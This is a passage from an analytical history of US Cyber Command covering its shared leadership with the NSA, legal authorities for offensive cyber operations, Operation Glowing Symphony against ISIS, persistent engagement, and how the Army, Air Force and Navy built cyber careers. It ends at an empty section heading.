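For Cyber Command, the group argued that military doctrine does not put intelligence officers in control of combat. The NSA had supported Central Command in Iraq and Afghanistan without sharing a leader with it, and the group thought it could do the same for Cyber Command. The comparison was weak in 2013, because Central Command had its own aircraft and troops, while Cyber Command relied on the NSA's tools and access to networks for much of its work. The comparison would become stronger as Cyber Command developed its own tools and access.

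The White House rejected the proposal before it published the report. On December 13, 2013, a US official said that one officer would continue to run both organizations, according to *US to keep NSA and cyber command chief's job unified* (2013).

Obama later changed his mind. In 2016 Carter and the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, backed a split. According to Warner, the Washington Post reported that they had also recommended removing Admiral Michael Rogers, who held both jobs. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes Rogers's view that "the right answer in the long term is to separate the two", but he thought Cyber Command was not ready for it.

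Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, publicly accused the administration of rushing. Congress then wrote conditions into the defense act for fiscal year 2017. Section 1642 barred the Pentagon from ending the dual-hat unless the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs' chairman both certified that doing so would not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They also had to assess how far the command depended on the NSA, and the department had to determine whether it had met these conditions:

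- Both organizations had enough infrastructure for their own missions.
- Systems were in place to plan and direct military cyber operations and to keep them from interfering with other operations.
- The available tools and weapons could achieve the required effects.
- The military could collect the intelligence it needed and prepare for operations on foreign networks.
- It could train people, test tools and rehearse missions.
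- The Cyber Mission Force, the command's 133 operational teams, was fully capable.

Obama signed the act on December 23, 2016, but objected to the section. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (Obama, 2016), he agreed that the dual-hat had once suited "a fledgling CYBERCOM", but wrote that the command had since matured and each organization now needed a leader who could concentrate on it. He wanted a phased separation in which the NSA would continue to support operations, and he thought Congress's conditions would slow the government down. He had less than a month left in office and could do little more than pass his view on to the next administration.

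The requirement for two signatures gave the Secretary of Defense and the country's highest-ranking officer a veto each. Most of the conditions also required judgment. The teams reached full capability in 2018, but no similar milestone could prove that Cyber Command had enough infrastructure or good enough tools.

For a time, a split seemed likely. In August 2017 President Trump announced that Cyber Command would become a full combatant command, and Defense Secretary James Mattis was to advise within 60 days on separating it from the NSA, according to Kahn (2017) in *Bobby Chesney and Michael Sulmeyer on NSA and Cyber Command*. Mattis left the dual-hat arrangement in place. Di Pane (2019) reported in *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* that many people still thought a split was "both inevitable and necessary".

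Trump's appointees tried again to split the two posts after he lost the 2020 election. Trump had replaced the Pentagon's civilian leaders with acting officials, and Chesney's *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* (2020) calls their plan an "eleventh-hour push". War on the Rocks reports that the plan went to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Military leaders rebuffed it, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The two-signature rule probably mattered, because the acting officials had only a few weeks left and could not lawfully split the posts without the chairman.

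The Biden administration studied whether to separate the two jobs instead of trying to force a split. In 2022 the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence sponsored a review led by Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. General Timothy Haugh, who later led both organizations, said the review had concluded that separate leaders would make national security "more costly and less decisive". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes Haugh and adds that the sponsors and the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs then decided to keep the dual-hat arrangement. Congress began requiring an annual briefing on how the two organizations worked together.

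Haugh's predecessor, General Paul Nakasone, likewise said the review had found "compelling evidence" for keeping the existing structure. Dunford was a credible choice to lead the review because he held neither job. But Nakasone and Haugh each held both jobs, so their summaries are weaker evidence than the review itself would be.

### The second Trump administration

The idea of a split came up again when Trump returned to office in 2025. Project 2025, a conservative plan for his second term, had called for one, and his transition advisers had considered it. In April the administration fired Haugh and his civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble, without publicly explaining Haugh's removal. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the deputy commander of Cyber Command, became acting head of both organizations.

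The White House had planned to choose a new NSA deputy and then review the dual-hat arrangement, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. If it had decided on a split, the NSA would have gotten its first civilian director. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials concluded over the following months that separation would be too much trouble. They expected that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and that putting the organizations fully back together would take another three.

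The Record's anonymous sources knew of no presidential memo or other formal decision. In June Hegseth told senators that the administration was keeping the dual-hat but could still review it, and a White House official later said that nobody had made a long-term decision. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the arrangement, writing that it helped both organizations do better than either could alone.

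Congress added another obstacle to splitting the jobs in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Section 1508 bars the Pentagon from using funds to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander. The Record concludes that this effectively preserves the dual-hat. But the quoted words do not mention the NSA, so someone who wanted to split the jobs could argue that the NSA directorship was never one of the commander's responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section only as a limit on changing the commander's authorities. The joint certification required by the 2017 act protects the dual-hat more directly.

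Trump passed over Hartman and nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd for both jobs. Rudd had been deputy commander of Indo-Pacific Command and worked in special operations, but had little background in cyber operations. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the nomination and called Rudd "not qualified for this job". The Senate confirmed Rudd 71 to 29 on March 10, 2026, while Cyber Command was supporting a war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander*.

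Cyber Command and the NSA had by then gone more than 11 months without a permanent leader. Because the two shared a leader, Haugh's removal left both under an acting head, a drawback of the dual-hat that GAO's list had not included. Hartman was an experienced replacement, and the command supported operations against Iran and in Venezuela during those months, so the gap did not stop its work. But an acting leader may find it harder to make long-term changes or resist pressure from above.

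Rudd defended the arrangement in April, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee that it let him make decisions "at the speed of war" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

### Why the dual-hat has lasted

Cyber Command began with a shared leader because it was inexperienced, but that can't fully explain why it still has one. By 2018, all 133 of its teams were ready and it was a full combatant command. By 2026, Rudd reported, it controlled nearly $4 billion of the defense budget. Hegseth and his colleagues still expected a separation to take years.

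Shared access to the same computers has been a more lasting reason to keep one leader. Even a fully equipped Cyber Command would sometimes want to disable a computer that the NSA was using to spy. It could try to break into the computer separately, but a second intrusion would give the target another chance to notice. Someone would still have to decide whether to disable the computer or keep collecting intelligence from it. Nobody has proposed another decision-maker whom both sides would clearly trust, and the dual-hat arrangement provides one without a new law or committee.

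The arrangement may also have made separation harder. As long as Cyber Command can borrow what it needs from the NSA, it has less reason to spend money on replacements, and officials can truthfully say that it is not ready to separate. A deadline might have forced Cyber Command to build more of its own tools and infrastructure, but it could also have left the command weaker during the change.

Politics has also favored delay. An administration can keep the dual-hat just by filling the job when it becomes vacant, but ending it requires two senior officials to certify that the change is safe and the president to accept years of disruption for benefits that may arrive under a successor. Officials estimated in 2025 that it would take six years, longer than a presidential term. The attempts to end the arrangement in 2016 and 2020 both came in an administration's last months, leaving little time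 to meet the legal conditions or overcome objections.

The officers with the most detailed knowledge have usually argued against an early split. Rogers told Congress in May 2017 that it would hurt the mission, and Nakasone, Haugh, Hartman and Rudd later defended the dual-hat. They had seen secret decisions that outsiders could not see, so their agreement deserves some weight. But each of them was leading both organizations, or had already led them, when taking a position, and a split would have meant giving up half of the job.

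The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could order a study by people outside the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence's office. To improve on GAO's survey of opinions, the researchers would need to examine a sample of decisions and determine how long each took, what intelligence the NSA lost, and whether the military operation achieved enough to justify the loss.

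## Legal authority and operations since 2010

Cyber Command became the Defense Department's headquarters for network operations in 2010, but it did not have permission to attack anyone. Robert Gates stated in his founding order that it gave the military no new powers. This caused little trouble on the department's own networks. Warner writes that the command defended them under a standing operation called Gladiator Phoenix, which Gates endorsed in early 2011. But disabling a computer in another country could offend an ally, deprive an intelligence agency of a source or provoke retaliation. Other departments therefore wanted a say in such operations, and the president kept many of the decisions.

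For years the command rarely carried out offensive operations. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) mentions an official who could count the command's operations over roughly a decade on "less than two fingers", and a member of Congress who said the Defense Department had gone five years without an offensive operation. These counts depend on what qualifies as an operation, since the command was attacking the Islamic State's servers by 2016.

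### The 2012 directive

In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20, which replaced a directive from 2004. The administration published only a summary, but the top-secret text, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, later became public.

The directive mainly covered "cyber effects operations", which manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers or data outside US government networks. It classed these operations as defensive if they countered an attack or other malicious activity, and as offensive otherwise. It did not cover network defense that the network's owner had agreed to, and it let most spying continue under existing procedures.

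Suppose criminals are flooding an American bank's website with traffic from a server in Portugal. The bank can filter the traffic, and the FBI can ask the Portuguese police to seize the server. Under the directive, the US government should rely on such measures if they will work in time. If they won't, it may act against the server itself, but with the least intrusive method feasible and normally with Portugal's consent. It may act without consent in three cases: if the president has approved a military action that allows for this, if the United States is defending itself and tells Portugal afterward, or if the president makes an exception.

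The president also had to approve any operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property or the economy, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to foreign policy. Operations with effects inside the United States normally needed his approval too. In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense could order a limited, nonlethal defensive operation without waiting for the president.

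Disputes over policy went first to a working group run by the president's national security staff, and then to a committee of all the interested departments. Disputes that remained unresolved went to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and finally to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members. At each level officials had to weigh the benefits of an operation against the possible loss of intelligence, the risk of retaliation and the precedent it would set for other countries.

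The directive restricted network attacks more than preparation for them. It described the attacks' possible effects as "ranging from subtle to severely damaging" and ordered the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to plan which foreign systems the United States should be able to attack. CyberScoop later reported that critics of the approval process said it delayed operations for no good reason, while supporters said it made officials think through the repercussions. Operation Glowing Symphony provided some evidence for both views.

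### Planning Operation Glowing Symphony

The Islamic State (ISIS) used the internet to publish battlefield videos, recruit followers and encourage attacks abroad. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter thought Cyber Command was doing too little about it. According to Nextgov's *Carter calls on Cybercom to intensify online push against ISIS* (2016), he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs visited the command on January 27, 2016, to ask it to do more. The command had been attacking individual ISIS servers, but the group quickly replaced them.

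That May the command created Joint Task Force ARES, first led by General Edward Cardon, the head of Army Cyber Command. NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* reports that the task force combined operators, computer forensics specialists, linguists and analysts who had followed ISIS for years. One member, a Marine reservist whom NPR calls only Neil, noticed that ISIS distributed its propaganda worldwide through just 10 core accounts and servers. Attacking all of them at once might do more lasting damage than the earlier attacks had. Junior members such as Neil briefed generals directly, because Cardon thought they often knew better than senior officers what was possible.

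Many of the servers were outside Iraq and Syria, where US forces were fighting, and also held civilian data. The task force spent months running small missions to show that it could remove ISIS files without disturbing other files on the same machine, such as hospital records.

*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the sequence from declassified orders and briefings. The planned start date in the table comes from a Washington Post report, *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017).

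| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Cyber Command receives an order to support the campaign against ISIS |
| April 12, 2016 | A briefing sets out a very general concept |
| May 5, 2016 | Orders establish Joint Task Force ARES |
| September 12, 2016 | Planners finish a concept of operations |
| End of September 2016 | Planned start |
| November 8, 2016 | Strategic Command's order authorizes the operation |
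| November 9, 2016 | Cyber Command issues its own detailed order |

More than a year passed between the first order and the creation of the task force, so disagreements with other agencies explain only part of the time it took to act.

### The agencies that had to agree

The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside the war zone, including European allies, that might be hosting ISIS material. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the State Department wanted to warn those governments, especially allied ones, because they feared losing their help with police work, intelligence and counterterrorism. Carter, General Joseph Dunford of the Joint Chiefs and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, answered that the military already had the authority to proceed. They also argued that a warning could leak, which would alert ISIS and reveal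 Cyber Command's methods to other adversaries.

Germany was particularly sensitive because of earlier revelations that the NSA had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. One former official asked Nakashima how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without telling them.

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes the approval process from the command's perspective. Each mission needed a package containing a concept of operations, a legal review, an assessment of the political and military effects, and an estimate of the intelligence the mission would gain or lose. Planners briefed the State Department and the Secretary of Defense's policy office, held a conference with the other participants, and sent the package to the Justice Department. A targeting board also confirmed that ISIS was a valid military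 target.

Other agencies then sent back formal objections, called "non-concurs". Cyber Command's leaders met with senior officials at those agencies but could not resolve all of the objections. Rogers took the rest to Carter, and a series of Deputies and Principals Committee meetings followed. The participants changed the plan, and Carter ordered the operation. In the end the government notified about 15 countries, according to Nakashima, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six.

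By the published dates, authorization came about six weeks late. U.S. Cyber Command's review attributes the delay to negotiations and says it prevented the command from doing something "as originally designed", but the description of what that was is redacted. The review also says that planners coordinated the operation with the offensive in Mosul, the largest city ISIS held in Iraq. That offensive began in mid-October, so Cyber Command probably missed its opening weeks. But the review also concludes that officials settled the objections in a way that still let the timing achieve "the desired effect". The public record does not show how much the delay affected the operation.

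Former officials defended the debate in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, a Wall Street Journal report (Volz, 2020). They said nobody disputed whether to act, only how widely, and one called part of it "a classic debate of collect vs destroy".

Some of the operation's problems arose within Cyber Command. CyberScoop, citing the declassified reviews, reports that staff had difficulty vetting targets and collecting data. The command had planned to copy ISIS files but was not ready for the amount it obtained, and it had no settled policy for handling the files. Michael Martelle, who studied the documents, told C4ISRNET that the command's staff "had to learn on the fly".

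### Results and Carter's verdict

On the first night, in November, the task force took over the 10 core accounts and servers, locked ISIS media workers out and deleted files. It then worked through a longer list of targets for several hours. It continued the attacks over the following months, partly by causing faults that ISIS members would mistake for ordinary computer trouble.

Cyber Command reviewed the operation after 30 and 120 days and judged both times that it had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain", according to The Washington Times (2020). Three people who knew of later internal reports told NPR that most of the group's media servers were still down after six months. But about a month into the campaign, US intelligence officers concluded that ISIS was restoring the material or moving it to new servers, and that the effect was short-lived at best.

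A former defense official told Nakashima that the military tended to count a temporary disruption as success, while intelligence analysts wanted proof of a lasting effect. A few days of disruption might be enough to confuse ISIS during a battle, but stopping recruitment required keeping the videos offline.

Outside researchers found less propaganda but could not say why. Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint saw a dip in ISIS releases from mid-October until January. It began before Glowing Symphony, at about the time of the Mosul offensive, and Kohlmann pointed out that many ISIS video producers had been killed. Martelle cites a George Washington University study of English-language extremist accounts on Twitter. Their activity had been falling since February 2016, with periodic recoveries, but after November it dropped sharply and did not recover. The later drop fits the operation's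 timing better, although Twitter was also closing extremist accounts in those years.

Cyber Command's support for ground forces is easier to assess in one operation against ISIS. General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, said his forces knew where the group's main command posts were but not its alternates. They used cyber and space capabilities to make the main posts unusable, watched the leaders move to the alternates, and then struck both sets of posts. Townsend called the operation a success, but it took weeks to plan and the benefit lasted only about a week.

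Carter left office in January 2017. That October, he wrote in *A Lasting Defeat*, his account of the campaign against ISIS, that he was "largely disappointed in Cyber Command's effectiveness" (Carter, 2017). He said it had never produced effective weapons or techniques, and that intelligence agencies had tried to delay or prevent the use of anything promising. He thought an international effort to answer ISIS propaganda with other messages did have a real impact.

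Carter's criticism is more credible because he had pushed for the campaign and had reason to want it to look good. Warner objects that Carter left office just as the ground offensive was accelerating and cyber support for it was growing. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, later praised that support. But Carter was judging more than Glowing Symphony's first weeks, since Cyber Command had been under orders to help since March 2015.

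### The changes in rank, law and policy in 2018

On May 4, 2018, Cyber Command became a full combatant command, as Congress had directed in the defense act for fiscal year 2017. This removed Strategic Command from the chain of command. The authorization for Glowing Symphony had formally been an amendment to a Strategic Command order, and Cyber Command had briefed Strategic Command's leader on the agencies' objections. The change did not reduce the number of outside agencies that could object.

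That August, Congress also addressed whether secret military network attacks had to follow the rules for covert action. US law treats a secret effort to influence events abroad as "covert action" if the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but it was unclear whether a secret network attack far from any battlefield could qualify. The defense act for fiscal year 2019 established that it could. The act also let the president order Cyber Command to disrupt attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" against the United States, including interference in elections.

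President Trump rescinded Obama's directive the same month. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is still classified. A Joint Staff official cited by the Congressional Research Service said the memorandum delegates authority to the Secretary of Defense to conduct effects operations "for a particular mission". This suggests that the White House approves the mission and the Secretary approves operations within it, without taking each dispute to the cabinet. Current and former officials told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony was one motive for the change, and that the new rules require less review by other agencies.

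A White House cybersecurity official said in 2019 that the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. Congress could not easily test this claim because lawmakers waited more than 17 months for the documents they needed to oversee operations under the memorandum, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*. Representative Jim Langevin was reassured once the documents arrived. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, but the Congressional Research Service still listed it as governing policy in December 2025.

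Faster approval would have helped Cyber Command start Glowing Symphony on time, but the command would still have had nowhere to store the captured files, and ISIS could still have uploaded its videos again.

### From deterrence to persistent engagement

Until about 2018, American strategy for cyberspace relied mainly on deterrence, which means threatening retaliation severe enough that an opponent decides not to attack. In 2013 Keith Alexander, the command's first leader, was confident that this worked against major attacks by other states, but he told Congress that "we are not deterring the seemingly low-level harassment" of American networks. A foreign intelligence service that steals files a little at a time can reasonably expect the United States not to start a war over any single theft.

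In a public paper in March 2018, Cyber Command proposed an alternative called "persistent engagement", which means operating against hostile hackers continuously, in peacetime as well as war, and as close as possible to where their activity starts. The purpose is to learn what they are planning, disrupt it before it reaches American networks, and make them spend more effort on their own defense. The Defense Department adopted the idea that September and called its broader strategy "defend forward".

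Kenneth Rapuano, a senior defense official, told Congress in 2020 that defending forward could involve collecting information about hostile hackers, exposing their tools publicly or disrupting them directly. All of these depend on staying inside foreign networks, because access gained earlier may no longer work. The new doctrine therefore depended on the new approval rules, since a command that needed cabinet meetings for each operation could hardly have worked this way.

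Other states could do the same and cite the American example. Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, warned in NPR's report that an arms race in cyberspace "could come back to haunt the United States".

The 2018 midterm elections were the first prominent test. General Paul Nakasone, who had commanded Joint Task Force ARES when Glowing Symphony began, led Cyber Command by then. History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020) explains that he modeled a new "Russia Small Group" from the command and the NSA on the task force, instead of working through the headquarters normally assigned to Europe. The group conducted offensive operations against people planning to interfere. When other countries invited it, the group also sent specialists to look for Russian intruders on those countries' networks. Nakasone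 made the group permanent before the 2020 election.

The invited searches, called "hunt forward" missions, became a regular part of Cyber Command's work. Its staff look for malicious software on the host's networks, help remove it, and often publish samples so that security companies can update their products. The host has consented, so these missions largely avoid the dispute over permission that delayed Glowing Symphony.

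### Operations and authority by 2026

In his April 2026 statement to Congress, General Joshua Rudd gave the most recent detailed public account of the command's operations. He reported more than two dozen hunt forward missions in 2025 and more than 100 deployments to over 30 countries in recent years. He also praised the command for providing "cyber effects and intelligence" to Southern Command during Operation Absolute Resolve, the US military operation in Venezuela, but did not say what the effects were. The command was also supporting operations against Iran, drug cartels and ransomware gangs.

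The command was therefore supporting several campaigns at once, whereas an official had once counted its offensive operations on his fingers. Rudd said the administration's new *Cyber Strategy for America* gave the command "additional operational latitude", but did not say how much. He also said its forces met readiness standards but were too few for the threats they faced.

Civilian leaders can still withdraw permission. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a one-day pause in offensive operations against Russia. The Defense Department reportedly denied that any such order existed.

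The government can also attack foreign networks through organizations other than Cyber Command. On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that will let approved private companies conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security will run the program. Companies must pass a screening, sign a contract and get written approval before each operation. *Cyber Offensive*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, connects the program to the national strategy that Rudd had cited. The memorandum extends to private firms a version of the authority that Cyber Command had spent years gaining.

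### Has the command made the country safer?

Warner thinks it has, mainly because of its defensive work. He argues that adversaries would have kept building their own capabilities even if the United States had not, and that American commanders can still control their forces despite constant attempts to break in. He calls its offensive achievements more modest. His view is plausible, but it depends on imagining what would have happened without Cyber Command, and he concedes that the government would probably have improvised other arrangements.

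The record on military networks is mixed. In 2013, three years after the command began work, intruders got into a huge unclassified network used by the Navy and Marine Corps. Rogers, then the Navy's cyber commander, called it a significant penetration and used it to push for longer-term improvements. Rudd reported that Chinese hackers were still trying to "burrow into" critical infrastructure outside the military in 2026 to prepare for a future conflict. Persistent engagement has not stopped those attempts, though there might have been more without it.

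The 2018 and 2020 elections passed without significant foreign disruption. Senator Mike Rounds, who had heard classified briefings, asked Nakasone whether it was fair to say that the lack of disruption in 2018 was "not a coincidence". Nakasone replied only that election security had been the top priority. Without Russian records, outsiders cannot tell whether Cyber Command stopped a serious attempt or Russia had planned less than in 2016.

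Hunt forward missions leave better evidence, because anyone can examine the published malware and check whether security products now block it. Nakasone's claim that these releases had protected millions of systems is harder to check, because it depends on how many of those systems the hackers would otherwise have attacked.

Secrecy limits the evidence for almost every other claim. Censors have blacked out much of the Glowing Symphony reviews, including most of the planners' measures of success. Officials also choose which operations to discuss, and they have more reason to give interviews about successes than failures. Even access to the classified information would not settle every question, because U.S. Cyber Command's 30-day review rated the task force's execution in detail but recommended that future planners set measurable standards for an operation's effect on the enemy.

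## People, careers and the proposal for a separate cyber service

Like every combatant command, Cyber Command depends on the services for its people. It can say which skills it wants, but each service decides how many people to train, how long they stay and what experience helps them get promoted. This works well enough for most commands. The Air Force would train pilots even if Central Command never asked for any, because flying is its main job, but no service had as strong a reason to train people to break into computers.

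In 2010 Keith Alexander, the first head of Cyber Command, asked the Army to send him its cyber forces. The Army had none, according to Andrew Hall, a retired colonel who once directed the Army Cyber Institute. "We didn't know what General Alexander meant," Hall said (quoted in Lonergan and Snyder, 2025, *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*).

### The Cyber Mission Force

Warner puts the number of people working on networks at roughly 11,000 across Cyber Command and its service components in the command's early years. Each service organized and trained them differently, so it was hard to tell how much the Defense Department could put into a particular operation. Alexander told Congress in early 2012 that the command was "critically short" of skilled people. He wanted every service to train to the same standard.

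In late 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the Cyber Mission Force, with 133 teams and 6,187 posts. A leading congressman told Alexander that the manpower required was "enormous". Each service had to build a set number of teams and fill 42 kinds of job.

| Type of team | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| National Mission Teams | 13 | Watch foreign hackers and block attacks on the country |
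| Combat Mission Teams | 27 | Conduct operations for the other combatant commanders |
| Support teams | 25 | Provide analysis and planning for the national teams (8) and the combat teams (17) |
| Cyber Protection Teams | 68 | Defend military networks and the most important missions |

Alexander wanted commanders to be able to request a cyber team like any other unit and know roughly what it could do. Team members trained individually at service schools and the NSA, then together to a joint standard. The services finished creating the teams in 2016, but the last ones did not become fully capable until mid-2018, more than five years after Carter's decision. Up to 14 more teams were approved in 2022.

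Just over half of the original teams were protection teams, but these 68 teams could not look after the military's millions of computers. Ordinary administrators still did the daily work of patching and configuring them. In 2015 Cyber Command gained a new headquarters, led by DISA's director, to oversee that work.

The Cyber Mission Force gave the services a common standard for training but not for careers. Each service still decided whether someone good at cyber work could keep doing it and get promoted.

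### Three services, three kinds of career

The Army had struggled for years to staff its network units with technical specialists. When it set up an early network operations unit at Fort Meade in 2000, only about half of the first three dozen people were technically qualified. In the mid-2000s, another of its network battalions had eight active-duty members working alongside about 190 contractors, 30 civilians and 60 reservists. The Army prefers officers who can lead any kind of unit, and it had traditionally left technical work to enlisted soldiers. In the late 1990s it created a separate career field for information specialists, but senior officers still assumed that people specialized because they could not succeed in a combat branch. The Army abolished the field in 2006.

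In August 2014 the Army created a cyber branch. A branch, such as infantry or artillery, is the professional community that trains soldiers from the start of their careers and gives them much of their identity. It would have been easier to leave cyber work to the Signal Corps and military intelligence, where most of the talent already was, or to make it a "functional area" that officers join later, as the Army did for space. Lonergan and Snyder point out that the Army did not create an aviation branch until almost four decades after the Air Force became independent.

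The Air Force reclassified more people at once, but mostly just changed their title. On April 30, 2010, its whole field of communications and information officers, more than 3,000 people, became cyberspace officers. (Lonergan and Snyder date the new field to 2009.) The Air Force had originally planned to include intelligence, electronic warfare and space specialists as well. But its combat command would not give up its electronic warfare people, and its intelligence agency did not want to lose staff to a field it would not control. The communications officers were happy to join because they expected to gain status. Lonergan and Snyder quote the scholar Sarah White, who called the change a "semantic rebranding" of an existing field.

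The Navy decided against a separate career field for cyber officers. In 2008 a group of officers studying the question for the chief of naval operations recommended a community of cyber officers equal to those who fight in ships, submarines and aircraft. But two successive chiefs, Admirals Michael Mullen and Gary Roughead, regarded cyberspace as one part of a larger problem of managing information. The Navy's codebreakers agreed, since they considered network operations part of their own job.

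That was reasonable, because the codebreakers had many of the necessary skills. But it left the Navy with awkward arrangements for everyone else. In 2010 it created a small specialty for engineers with excellent academic records in computing. After six years, just as they were becoming experienced, they had to move to another specialty, so they could not rise above lieutenant in this one. The Navy created a distinct career field in 2023, after Congress intervened.

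### How the Army got its cyber branch

Lonergan and Snyder, who teach at Columbia University, wanted to know why the Army chose the option least like its usual practice. Mostly in 2022, they interviewed officers and civilians who had taken part. They also used oral histories from the Army Cyber School and articles that officers wrote before and after the branch began. They concluded that a small group of "culture entrepreneurs" set out to create a new culture inside the Army, combining the Army's customs with those of computer hackers. Many of them came from the fringes of the Signal Corps and military intelligence and ended up teaching or doing research at West Point. Some were already writing about a cyber branch in 2009.

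They did this by making the work look like combat. They wanted to call the branch "Cyber" rather than "Cyber Corps", because the Army's support branches tend to be called corps and the infantry isn't. They designed an insignia with crossed lightning bolts, which resembles the infantry's crossed rifles. Even the branch's number, 17, placed it between aviation (15) and special forces (18). The Army accepted all of this and officially made cyber a combat arm.

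The Army was less willing to change how it treated people. The culture entrepreneurs thought technical skill should count for more than rank or physical fitness, and that junior officers should be able to challenge senior ones who knew less. They also wanted a good programmer to be able to write code for 25 years without commanding anything. But the Army kept its central promotion boards, which favor officers who have led units, so technically skilled officers who want to advance have to move toward command. Sergeant Major Rodney Harris, an adviser at Army Cyber Command, said in 2013 that a soldier who stayed in one place for four or five years without promotion risked having to leave the Army, though he thought staying put was exactly right for a cyber soldier. One brigade commander chose leaders for a cyber unit with a test of mental and physical exhaustion, which the unit's members nicknamed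 the "hunger games".

Lonergan and Snyder describe the result as a "split personality". The branch has the symbols of a combat arm, but its members' careers still follow rules that suit other soldiers better. Lonergan and Snyder worry that skilled people will leave, and that those who stay will be too isolated to work well with the rest of the Army. Ten years before he became acting head of Cyber Command in 2025, William Hartman commanded the Army's first offensive cyber brigade. He was already concerned about this isolation then, and said that operators had to "learn to speak infantry".

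The best part of the study is its comparison of the services. All of them faced the same foreign hackers, so a growing threat cannot explain why the Army created a branch while the Navy declined to create even a career field. Rivalry with the Air Force explains some of the Army's urgency but not the design of the branch.

The claim that the change came from below is weaker. Much of the evidence comes from the culture entrepreneurs themselves, who were describing their own influence about eight years after the event. Lonergan and Snyder also write that senior leaders, especially Alexander and the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, largely drove the decision to create a branch. The culture entrepreneurs therefore probably had more influence on what the branch was like than on the decision to create it. The possible damage to operations is a hypothesis the study does not test.

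### Patching and the status of a warfighter

The Army's insignia and the Air Force's new job titles were both attempts to gain respect in a military that gives the most respect to people who fight. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell scholar of cybersecurity history, argues that only some kinds of network work gained this respect. She distinguishes work on threats from work on vulnerabilities. Threat work means attacking networks, watching for intruders and responding to them. Vulnerability work means patching software, configuring machines, managing passwords and training users.

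Officers could easily compare threat work to combat because it had a live opponent, while vulnerability work looked like maintenance. The first task force, which left most preventive work to others, had made a similar distinction in 1998.

The Army made the same choice when it had to supply a headquarters for Cyber Command. Its intelligence command and its network command both wanted the job, which came with money and a third star for the commander. The network command lost, partly because people thought it focused too little on threats. It had reportedly also been unreliable in helping the Army's emergency response team fix vulnerabilities, probably because repairs could take a network offline and annoy its users. The Army created a new headquarters and gave it operational control of both commands' cyber units. Later, the cyber branch took over attack and active defense, while many of the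 technicians who secured networks remained in support jobs.

The Air Force gave maintainers the same title as operators, but this didn't make them equals. Robert Lee, a lieutenant who led a cyber team, argued in 2013 that installing a vendor's patch was maintenance rather than defense, although he accepted that such work might matter even more. He thought a single training course for both groups prepared neither properly. In a later survey, another Air Force cyber officer complained that leaders were making "support" and "maintenance" into "dirty words" by calling everything operations.

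The Defense Department's own reviews suggest that this neglect may have weakened its network security. In September 2015, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs attributed about 80 percent of cyber incidents to poor user habits, poor network and data management, or badly built networks. A month later, the head of Cyber Command and the department's chief information officer called its networks "not defendable" and complained about unpatched machines. Together, the four leaders ordered 11 corrective tasks in a first program and 17 in a second.

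GAO checked on them in 2020. Seven of the 11 tasks in the first program had been due in 2016 but were still unfinished. Nobody knew the status of seven of the 17 tasks in the second, because nobody was responsible for making sure they were done. In 2019 the department's inspector general had found that the department did not consistently fix the weaknesses its own red teams discovered. The department had become much better at responding to intruders since Eligible Receiver in 1997, but it still had not fixed some known weaknesses.

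These reviews show that maintenance was poor, but they don't prove that low status was the reason. Old equipment made some tasks difficult, and the services had bought and run their networks separately for decades. By 2006 the Navy had merged more than 1,000 older networks into one, which greatly improved its security, and it did this without first giving its administrators the status of warriors. Still, status probably affects who does the work. An ambitious officer has good reason to avoid a job that colleagues regard as support and that seldom leads to command.

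Slayton takes no position on whether maintenance should count as warfighting. Lee's objection suggests that the military could reward maintenance without calling it warfighting, by giving it separate training and promotion. That might be easier than persuading pilots that updating software is a form of warfighting.

### The case for a separate service

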